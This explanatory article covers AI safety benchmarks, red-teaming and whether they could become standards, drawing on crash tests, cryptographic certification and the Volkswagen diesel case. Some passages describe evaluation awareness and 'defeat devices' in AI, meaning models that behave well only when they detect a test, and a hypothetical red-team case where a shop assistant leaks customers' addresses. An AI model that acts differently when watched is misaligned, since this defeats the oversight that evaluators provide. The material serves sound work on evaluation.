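# AI safety benchmarks and red-teaming as candidate standards

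## What are benchmarks, red-teaming and standards?

Benchmarks and red-teaming are two common ways of testing AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which evaluators run on many models to compare the scores. Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or by software, for inputs or situations that make a system behave harmfully. AI developers, government institutes and outside organisations all run such tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, found that companies and governments rely in part on the results when deciding whether to release a model. Lawmakers and standards bodies have also begun to refer to these tests, so it now matters whether any of them is good enough to serve as a standard. The answer depends on the test and on what people mean by "standard", which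 has at least five uses in this field.

### A benchmark and a red-team exercise

A hypothetical benchmark of 500 items measures whether chat assistants give safe advice about the home. In one item, the prompt, which is the text the evaluator sends to the model, is "I've run out of lamp oil. Can I use petrol in my oil lamp?" The model answers no, because petrol vapour catches fire far too easily, and suggests buying lamp oil. A grader then decides whether the answer is safe. The grader can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another AI model, and it often uses a rubric, a written description of what an answer must contain to earn each point. The rubric for this item requires a clear "no" and a reason, so the answer earns its point. A model that earns 430 of the 500 points scores 86%.

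Under a stricter rubric that also required advice on storing the petrol, the same answer would have scored zero. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Cost affects the choice of grader. Members of MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, wrote in IEEE Spectrum in April 2024 that a human rating often costs tens of dollars per response and that a full test set might hold tens of thousands of prompts. At those prices, grading one model by hand could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The consortium planned to have specialised AI models rate the responses and people check some of them.

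Benchmarks can also leak. If the 500 questions end up in a developer's training data, its next model may score well because it was trained on them. A held-out test guards against this by keeping its questions from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards institute NIST announced a programme of this kind in July 2026.

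Red-teaming starts with a harm and looks for ways to make the system cause it. Suppose an online shop hires testers to find out whether its assistant for order questions will disclose other customers' private details. The testers try to obtain five kinds of detail, including addresses and telephone numbers, and make eight attempts at each. Three of the forty attempts succeed, all for addresses. The testers find that the assistant can look up any order in the shop's records, so the shop's engineers restrict it to the orders of the logged-in customer. The testers then repeat the three successful conversations and try some new ones, and obtain no other customers' details.

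The attack success rate was 7.5% counted over attempts (3 in 40) and 20% counted over goals (1 in 5). Evaluators use the term for both, so the figure means little unless they state which one they counted.

The testers could adapt to this particular assistant, which a fixed list of questions cannot do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts that as red-teaming's key advantage. The report also warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, since testers with little access or few resources often miss flaws. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that there is no sharp line between automated red-teaming and safety benchmarking. A workable rule is that an exercise is a benchmark, whatever its makers call it, if every model receives the same list of attacks under the same scoring rule.

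"Evaluation" is an even looser term. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses it for any systematic assessment of an AI system, and notes that some people use it only for benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are mostly national governments. It uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others would call this a benchmark.

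### Can it, will it, and do the protections hold?

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to draw out its best performance. A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and other protections hold up under misuse. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody pushes it toward a particular behavior.

Tests of hacking illustrate the difference between capability, safeguards and propensity. To measure capability, an evaluator asks the model to break into a practice computer, with its protections switched off so that refusals do not hide what it can do. To measure safeguards, the evaluator switches the protections on and has testers pose as criminals who want help. To measure propensity, the evaluator gives the model an ordinary office task, leaves a poorly secured computer within reach, and watches whether the model breaks in without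 being asked.

A score of 90% means something different in each case. On the hacking test it is bad for safety, because such a test exists to show whether a model is nearing the point where it could enable severe harm, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains. On a mathematics test, a developer could present the same score as a strength. On the safeguard test, 90% is good if it is the share of criminal requests the model refused, and very bad if it is an attack success rate. In a propensity test, the meaning of 90% depends on whether the evaluator counted honest answers or lies.

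Low scores can also be misleading. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By this definition, a model can have a capability and still fail a test because of a confusing prompt, a missing tool or a refusal. Elicitation means removing such obstacles so that the model shows its full ability. Without it, a low score on a dangerous task may only reflect too little effort by the evaluator.

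NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that developers may make a model decline certain tasks for the general public if it proves very capable at hacking or biology, and may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release if it lies or does things outside its assignment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, calls for evidence of both capability and behaviour, since a dangerous capability does harm only if the system or its user acts on it. Sources classify the tests differently. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) counts attempts to persuade a model to give harmful help as capability testing, whereas the International Network's guidance treats safeguard testing as separate.

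Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a particular problem for propensity tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass and then behave differently in use.

All of these tests examine the model, whereas uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. An alarming answer from a model may provide no uplift if the same information is already available in a library. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for stopping as soon as harmful text appears and rarely checking what a motivated person could have managed with an ordinary web search.

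### Validity, repeatability and reproducibility

Evaluators cannot let an amateur try to build a biological weapon to see whether an AI model helps, so they use a stand-in, such as a multiple-choice test of the relevant knowledge. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures, which here is the model's ability to help an amateur and not just its recall of textbook facts. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning in several steps, the task is answering word problems from primary-school mathematics, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A benchmark can lack validity because the task represents the phenomenon poorly or because the metric is a poor measure of success at the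 task. If all 500 questions in the household benchmark were about fire, for example, the score would not measure how well a model gives advice on medicines. A related idea, external validity, is whether results from the test hold in ordinary use.

Repeatability is agreement between results when the same evaluator repeats a test, and reproducibility is agreement when different evaluators run it. Both terms come from metrology, the science of measurement, and both are forms of precision. JCGM, the international committee that keeps the field's official vocabulary, defines precision in *2.15 measurement precision* as the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements under specified conditions. Repeatability and reproducibility differ only in those conditions. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* lists the same procedure, operators, equipment and location, within a short time,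 for repeatability, while JCGM lists different locations, operators and measuring systems for reproducibility. If one laboratory gives a model 86% on the household benchmark on Monday and 85% on Tuesday, the benchmark looks repeatable. If a second laboratory gets 74%, the benchmark is not very reproducible, and someone should compare the harnesses.

Neither kind of agreement establishes validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score repeatedly while missing much of what it should cover.

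### Five things that people call a standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated or continuous use, and with which compliance "is not compulsory". People who work on AI testing use the word more broadly, for documents with quite different purposes.

A shared vocabulary settles what words mean. ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007) does this for measurement in general. For red-teaming, a vocabulary might settle whether an "attempt" is one message or a whole conversation.

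A test method specifies how to run a test. For the household benchmark, it would list the 500 questions, the number of times to ask each one, the grader and the harness. Two laboratories that follow the method should get similar scores, but it does not set an acceptable score.

A reporting format specifies what evaluators must disclose but lets them choose the test. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes one in which evaluators state, among other things, which capabilities and properties they measured and whether they used text, images or both.

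A pass mark is the result that counts as good enough, such as 95% safe answers. It needs a specified test method, because almost any model would pass with a lenient enough grader. For dangerous capabilities, the mark is an upper limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that one developer, Magic, set numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks in its safety policy. Crossing a threshold triggers further dangerous-capability tests and protective measures, or a halt to development.

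A management process sets out who in an organisation keeps the list of risks, who approves a release, and when tests must be repeated. A company can follow such a process fully and still release a model that scores 40% on the household benchmark, because the process only ensures that someone with authority saw the score and took responsibility for the decision.

One document can serve several of these purposes. The European Union's definition of a technical specification, for example, covers terminology, test methods, and levels of performance or safety.

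### Who writes standards, and how one becomes binding

The best-known international standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which jointly publish many computing standards under the label "ISO/IEC". Europe has three organisations of its own. CEN and Cenelec work through national representatives, while companies and other interested parties take part directly in ETSI, the telecommunications institute. The European Union lists voluntary application, consensus and openness among this system's founding principles.

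NIST, a US government agency, develops ways of measuring AI systems, contributes to standards that others write and promotes their use, according to its *AI Test, Evaluation, Validation and Verification (TEVV)*. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when US agencies began using "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI". NIST's guidance is voluntary too. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft in January 2026, refers to voluntary adoption.

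Industry groups also write documents. MLCommons set out to build a safety benchmark that would summarise results in a single grade, like a car's safety rating. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for outside testing. NPR calls AEF-1 a standard, but it would not be one under the EU definition unless a recognised body adopted it.

Ignoring a voluntary standard is not in itself illegal, but a buyer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract, and a legislature can make it binding on everyone by naming it in a statute. Standardising a test means agreeing on one way to run it, while codifying it means writing the test, or a required result, into binding rules. Either can happen without the other. If a legislature codifies a test before evaluators have agreed on how to run it, each company can choose the version that suits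 it.

The EU usually takes a less direct route. A law states a requirement in general terms, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asks one of the three European standards organisations to draft a standard that fills in the detail by a set deadline. Representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to adopt the draft. A standard made this way to help apply an EU law is called a harmonised standard. If the Commission finds that the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then usually gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat its product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. The standard is voluntary, so a company may prove compliance some other way, but it must then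 design and defend that proof itself, and few companies will see much reason to do so.

Conformity assessment establishes whether a product, process or organisation meets the stated requirements. If a harmonised standard contained the household benchmark and a pass mark of 95%, the assessor would run the 500 questions as the standard prescribes and compare the score with the pass mark. The law determines whether the developer may do this itself or must use an outside laboratory. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that such a laboratory is competent to do the work. It applies to the laboratory, not the model, so a developer cannot cite an accredited tester as evidence of safety without also showing what the tester found.

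## What must a test satisfy before it can become a standard?

A standards body can adopt any test its members agree on, even a poor one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper about outside bodies that would check AI developers' claims, argues that a method's origin, popularity or professional standing is not enough to make it credible. Its users also need evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limits. For a test to become a standard, this means meeting eight conditions. Crash tests, encryption product certification and diesel emission tests have faced much the same conditions for decades, and AI evaluators can learn at least as much from the failures of these programs as from their successes.

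### Eight conditions and the reasons for them

A test must define the property it measures. Otherwise two competent graders can disagree about the same answer without either being wrong, as they might over petrol storage in the household benchmark. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of existing benchmarks, found that only 38% tied their definitions or stand-in measures to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The review describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which both the choice of tasks and the metric can distort the result. Evaluators have no reliable measure yet for some properties. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes listing these separately from the properties evaluators can already verify, which would at least keep a certificate from covering things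 nobody had measured.

A test's procedure must be complete enough for a second laboratory to run it without help from the first. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, should demand reproducible evidence before it publishes safety claims about the most advanced models. The paper notes that EU officials treat peer-reviewed research as input to standards, so a result that nobody can reproduce could end up in a rule.

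Every result also needs a stated uncertainty. Suppose the pass mark is 95% and a model scores 95.4% on a test of only 500 questions. The margin of error is several times larger than 0.4 points, so the laboratory cannot tell whether the model meets the standard. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) compares a benchmark score without data on grader agreement to a clinical measurement from an unvalidated instrument. The paper treats such gaps as a scientific weakness in academic comparisons and as "a governance failure" in safety certifications.

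Evaluators should establish that a test is reproducible before anyone adopts it. Otherwise, once a certificate has commercial value, developers have a reason to take their models to whichever laboratory gives the highest scores. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), describes the aim as a test run in Nairobi that carries the same weight in New York. It also reports that laboratories running deeper safety evaluations rarely use interoperable protocols.

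A pass mark such as 95 needs evidence that models that reach it lead to less harm. The makers of the household benchmark would have to show that people who rely on passing models have fewer accidents than people who rely on failing ones, or at least make fewer dangerous mistakes in a trial.

The test must also make it hard for developers to raise a model's score without making the model safer. Developers will try to raise any score that customers or regulators care about, and they can do so by training on leaked questions or improving only the behaviour that the test examines, which leaves the risk unchanged.

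The laboratory needs accreditation, because even a detailed procedure leaves room for judgement. For example, the laboratory may have to decide whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because a tool was broken.

Finally, a test needs an owner with the power to revise or retire it. Questions leak, products change, and a test that every product passes no longer helps anyone choose between them.

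### Crash tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes ratings. No law requires carmakers to do well, but buyers can see the results. In its older frontal test, 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. By 2012, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), virtually every vehicle earned the top rating, "good", in that test. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of those vehicles were small-overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car strikes another vehicle, a tree or a pole. Such a crash often bypasses the frame that absorbs the energy in other collisions.

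IIHS therefore added a small-overlap test in 2012. A car with a dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, with 25% of the car's width making contact. The rating combines intrusion into the cabin, injury measurements from the dummy, and engineers' evaluation of how well the restraints controlled the dummy's movement. Only 3 of the first 11 cars earned good or acceptable ratings (Claims Journal, 2012), although all were luxury or near-luxury models. IIHS president Adrian Lund said most carmakers designed their vehicles "to ace" the existing frontal tests (Automotive Fleet, *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings*).

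Carmakers then redesigned their vehicles. When the programme began, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023 virtually all were good. To check whether the ratings were related to survival, IIHS compared them with driver deaths in police-reported frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type, weight and driver demographics. Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers were 12% less likely to die in a good-rated vehicle, 11% in an acceptable one and 5% in a marginal one. On these figures, moving from marginal to acceptable matters much more than moving from acceptable to good. The data covered all frontal crashes, and IIHS expects a larger effect in the small-overlap crashes that the test imitates.

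The test also left the passenger side unchecked. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers ran passenger-side crash tests on seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson performed well enough for a good rating. The Toyota RAV4 would have earned a poor one, with 13 inches more intrusion than on the driver's side. Carmakers had strengthened the part of the car that the test examined. This was not cheating, and IIHS had even encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant quicker improvements. IIHS later developed a passenger-side test, which The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) describes as virtually identical to the original except for the side of the impact and an added passenger dummy.

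IIHS ran its older moderate-overlap test on the passenger side of two of the SUVs and found little difference between the sides. It reasoned that countries with right-hand-drive cars run that test on the other side, so a car designed for the global market has to protect both. AI evaluators could get a similar benefit if several laboratories tested variants of the same property, because a developer could no longer do well by tuning for just one variant.

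The fixed procedure and the practice of replacing a test once nearly everyone passes it both carry over to AI. IIHS replaced its side-impact test gradually. According to its *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*, it published old and new ratings together and planned to keep requiring the old test for its safety awards until 2023. Benchmark makers could also run the old and new versions together, so that results from before and after the change remain comparable.

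The check against deaths will be harder to copy. IIHS needed a decade of crash records for it, and an AI equivalent would need records that link each harm to a particular model version. For the most severe harms, evaluators cannot wait for enough cases. A crash test also supports a narrow claim about a few kinds of collision, and the car's structure stays the same for years afterwards. People use a chat assistant for tasks its testers never thought of, and its developer may replace the model within weeks.

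### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that handles encryption inside a product. US federal agencies may buy only modules that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme dates from 1995, and its current requirements are in a federal standard called FIPS 140-3. Many private companies and foreign governments demand validated modules too, according to the draft guide *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026).

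Accredited laboratories do the testing, but the certification programme reviews their evidence and issues the certificate. This review matters because the vendor pays the laboratory. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes how a vendor hires a laboratory, which tests the module against published requirements and sends the evidence to the programme with a signed recommendation. Officials quickly review the submission and return any comments. The module then waits for a full review, "pending resource availability". The reviewers and the laboratory settle any remaining questions, sometimes with further tests, and the programme publishes the certificate.

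Validation is also slow. Celi and colleagues report that in recent years testing and validation could take up to two years, while software modules go through product cycles of weeks or months. They blame limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. The market analysis firm ABI Research says in *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. When the queue grew too long, the programme issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. The testing laboratory atsec says in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that these lasted two years instead of the usual five.

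Updates cause a further problem because a patch can change the module or its surroundings and invalidate the configuration that the laboratory tested. NIST acknowledges that federal users must then choose between installing the update promptly and keeping their validated status. AI developers would face the same choice far more often. ITU observes that models now update weekly, so annual certificates soon become outdated. A certificate that covered only one exact version would give a developer that found a dangerous flaw a reason to delay the fix, while one that included later versions would cover models that nobody had tested.

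The cryptographic programme eases this by accepting separate, smaller submissions for particular changes, such as a new algorithm or a fix for a known vulnerability. That works because engineers can usually say which parts of a module a change affects. Nobody can say as confidently which of an AI model's behaviours have stayed the same after further training. A standard for AI would therefore need its own rule about which changes require which tests, and that rule would have to favour rerunning the full set.

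Repeating an automated benchmark may be quicker than reviewing a cryptographic module. A laboratory could put the 500 household questions to each new version in an afternoon, but it could not repeat weeks of expert red-teaming for each one. NIST is also automating its cryptographic module programme. Celi and colleagues describe software that lists the evidence each type of module needs and checks submissions for gaps before an official sees them. NIST was introducing it in 2026, and people will still review each submission.

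Jake Taylor, who helped to set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 and now heads an AI company, wants to use the programme as a model. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes that federal agencies buy an AI system only if it comes with evidence of which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. He wants the tests to be public. Some worry that this would help people evade them, but he points out that the algorithms protecting federal systems are public too. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because those algorithms stay secure through a secret key, and a published list of questions has no equivalent. Volkswagen exploited a public emissions test by programming its diesel cars to recognise it and run their full emissions controls only then.

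### Diesel emissions

Regulators traditionally measure a car's exhaust on a chassis dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The car follows a fixed speed profile, which in the main US test for ordinary cars lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. The procedure even specifies the temperature of the laboratory. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that these public, standardised conditions let an independent party test fairly, but also let a manufacturer program its cars to behave differently during the test.

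Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the full emission controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. US law bans such software as a "defeat device".

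The first public evidence came from outside the regulators. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments and driven on highways, city streets and hills. Two of the cars had also passed the official test easily at a Californian state laboratory, emitting 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre against a limit of about 0.04. On the road, one exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and the other by a factor of 5 to 20. The laboratory results varied by only a few thousandths of a gram between repeats, so measurement error cannot explain the gap. The team warned against generalising from three vehicles. EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015, sixteen months after the report.

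The official test had a defined property, an exact procedure, a small margin of error and a legal limit. A second laboratory would probably have obtained the same reassuring result, because the software would have recognised the test there too. Meeting the other conditions therefore does not make up for using a test that the product can recognise, and agreement between laboratories can make a wrong result look more trustworthy.

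A standard with generous exceptions can fail even without deliberate deception. According to an article from the University of Michigan, the British, French and German governments later tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions, and about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory. Many manufacturers did not hide the software responsible and claimed that legal exemptions covered it.

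EPA changed its testing within a week of the notice. In a letter to manufacturers, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, Bunker (2015) announced that the agency might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably meet in normal use, in addition to the standard cycles, and reminded manufacturers that they must supply production vehicles on request. The fixed cycles still allowed cars to be compared, but manufacturers could no longer predict all the tests. The same combination would suit AI models, with a public benchmark for comparison and undisclosed tests under realistic conditions on the version customers use. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar approach, with compulsory comparisons between behaviour in tests and in deployment, and strict liability for anyone who builds a defeat device.

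The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because an AI model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. At Volkswagen, somebody wrote the software, and investigators could find it. Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of engine-control software and identified 406 potential defeat devices. Researchers cannot yet read a neural network's weights the way they read engine software. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* leaves open how the law should assign blame when no one installed the device. Realistic conditions are also harder to arrange for an AI model. Testers can drive a car on a public road, but a model may still notice that an evaluator wrote the task.

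### A checklist

How many of the conditions a standard must meet depends on its purpose. A reporting format needs no pass mark, for instance, while a rule that keeps a model off the market needs all eight. Before adopting a test, a standards body can ask for evidence that:

1. The standard defines the property, and the test measures that property.
2. Another laboratory can run the test from the written procedure alone, including the harness, the grader and the number of attempts.
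3. Every result carries a stated uncertainty.
4. Several laboratories have tested the same model and obtained results that agree within that uncertainty.
5. Any pass mark corresponds to a known difference in harm.
6. Developers cannot raise the score much without improving the property itself, and evaluators compare test results with behaviour in use.
7. An independent body has confirmed that the testers are competent.
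8. A named owner reviews the test on a fixed schedule, can retire it, and decides which changes to a model require a new test.

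## Does the same test give the same score twice?

A model can get different scores on what looks like the same test for five reasons. The evaluator may use different questions, the model may answer the same question differently, someone may change the prompt or settings, the grader may make mistakes, and a second laboratory may run the test differently. Evaluators can calculate the effect of the first two from their own results. Measuring the other three takes extra experiments, such as having people regrade a sample of answers or having another laboratory test the model.

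### The choice of questions

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 500 harmful requests to two models and counts violations, meaning answers that break the evaluator's safety rules. Model A has 15 (3%) and model B has 25 (5%). B looks worse, but a different 500 requests would have produced different counts.

The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For a violation rate p on n independent requests, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 0.76 points for A and 0.97 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.76² + 0.97²), or about 1.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the difference is 2 points, plus or minus 2.4. The interval includes zero, so the test has not established that A is safer than B, although a leaderboard would still rank A above B. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the evaluator would need about 1,500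 requests.

That calculation doesn't account for both models receiving the same requests. Some requests make almost any model fail, so the two failure counts tend to rise and fall together. A paired comparison removes this shared effect by using only the requests on which the models differ. Suppose both models fail on 13 requests, A alone fails on 2, and B alone fails on 12. The difference is still 2 points, but its standard error is now √(2 + 12 − 10²/500)/500, or 0.74 points. The interval shrinks to plus or minus 1.5 points and excludes zero, so the evaluator can say that B did worse.

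Pairing helps less when the two models share fewer failures. If they shared only one, the interval would stay at about 2.4 points. Nobody can work out the paired interval from the two published percentages, so a benchmark reporting format should require the result for every item.

The formula also assumes the requests are independent. If the evaluator wrote 100 scenarios and worded each one five ways, the 500 requests may carry little more information than 100 would. In the worst case, the unpaired interval grows from 2.4 points to 5.4.

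For rare harms, a perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears. If a model commits no violations in 500 requests, the formula gives an error of zero, which cannot be right. Dividing 3 by the number of requests works better in this case, and puts the upper 95% limit on the true violation rate at 0.6%. At that rate, a model that received a million such requests would comply with about 6,000 of them.

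### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

A score can describe how well a model did on a fixed set of questions, or estimate how well it would do on the larger population that those questions represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". It argues that evaluators often fail to say which one they mean and then attach the wrong margin of error.

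Two imaginary models illustrate the difference. Both score 86% on one run of the household benchmark's 500 questions, so that run cannot distinguish them. The first model always gets the same 430 questions right and the same 70 wrong, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 86%. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 3 points either way, because another 500 questions might include more of the kind it fails. The second model has an 86% chance of success on every question. After one run, both of its accuracies are uncertain by about 3 points, and ten runs reduce that to about 1 point.

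Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it assumes that

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b

where p is the probability that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, a is the AI model's ability, and b is how easy the question is. The method treats the values of b as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve from the data. Averaging p over the whole curve then gives the generalized accuracy.

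The researchers applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond, where they gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. The usual formula made the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide because it counted the choice of questions as a source of error, even though the questions were fixed. It was valid for generalized accuracy but imprecise. Running several trials per question narrowed the interval for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed it further. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so their ranking held for those questions but might not hold for similar ones.

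The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and one about judging whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent on each question in the table task, but their results varied more from question to question. A developer can look for what the failed table questions have in common, while many of the logic failures may disappear or move to other questions in the next run.

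The method can also expose odd questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the writers' labels may be wrong even for people.

Generalized accuracy is the right quantity for a pass mark, because customers will not ask the exact questions in the test. But the narrower intervals depend on assumptions, such as the bell curve, that evaluators can only partly check. The "population of similar questions" is also vague unless someone has defined it. Benchmark makers usually write or collect questions instead of drawing them at random from a known pool, and no formula can account for the kinds of question they leave out.

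All three benchmarks in the NIST report measure knowledge or reasoning. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses statistical mixed models on repeated runs of tests that include SafetyBench and BBQ, which measures social bias. The method can therefore be used for safety tests too, although there will be less information to estimate from when a model commits only 15 violations in 500 requests.

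### Repeating the run

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, yet its answers can still vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to causes such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and changes in how a busy server groups requests.

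The Princeton researchers studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times.

To measure consistency, the researchers took the share of the five runs in which an agent succeeded at a task, p, calculated (2p − 1)², and averaged the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always completes it, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. A task that the agent always fails also scores 1, so the average means little without the accuracy next to it. With only five runs, the measure also slightly overstates consistency. A task that the agent has an even chance of completing should score 0, but it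 will score 0.2 on average.

Consistency was low for every model. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and do not always use the same one. Agents were more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them.

When an agent's results vary between attempts, evaluators report both how often it succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time. An agent with a 70% chance of completing a task will succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, but it will succeed in all five only 17% of the time. The chance of at least one success suits a test of dangerous capabilities, where an attacker needs only one, while an airline that wants every refund to be correct needs the chance of succeeding every time.

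Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency with robustness, which is how well an agent copes with changed conditions, and predictability, which is how well its stated confidence matches its results, into a measure of overall reliability. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Recent models state more realistic levels of confidence and break fewer of the airline's rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation.

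These findings come from two benchmarks with one harness each, so they may not hold for agents in general. The comparison between types of model is also uneven, because the researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran at their defaults. According to the paper, readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier preprint.

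Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on the preprint and its 14 models, asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its draft guidance on benchmarks. It also asks evaluators not to present a single run as proof of a reliable capability. According to the comment, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether they fail the same tasks every time, which a single run cannot show. A company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but not if the failures change from run to run.

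Hacking tests show a similar spread. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two openly available models attempted each of 79 exercises ten times. On 57% of the exercises, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 49%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, probably because most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between the exercises.

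Five runs may be a reasonable minimum when the goal is an average. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) presents a statistical method that used 5 trials per task and came close to the results of 80. But repeating a run reduces only the error from chance in the run, and adding questions reduces only the error from the choice of questions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates that when the choice of harness causes most of the uncertainty, even unlimited additional tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

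### Prompt wording and settings

Two evaluators can word the same task differently. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task's instructions in five ways without changing their meaning, then compared accuracy on the rewritten and original tasks. Some models lost much more accuracy than others. The agents coped better with broken tools and changed data formats than with rephrased instructions. The latest models were generally a little less sensitive to rephrasing.

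Changing the prompt made no significant difference in the hacking tests, which seems to contradict this. But the evaluators changed only the general instructions on how to reason and did not rephrase the tasks. They tried just two alternatives, and their intervals were wide, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

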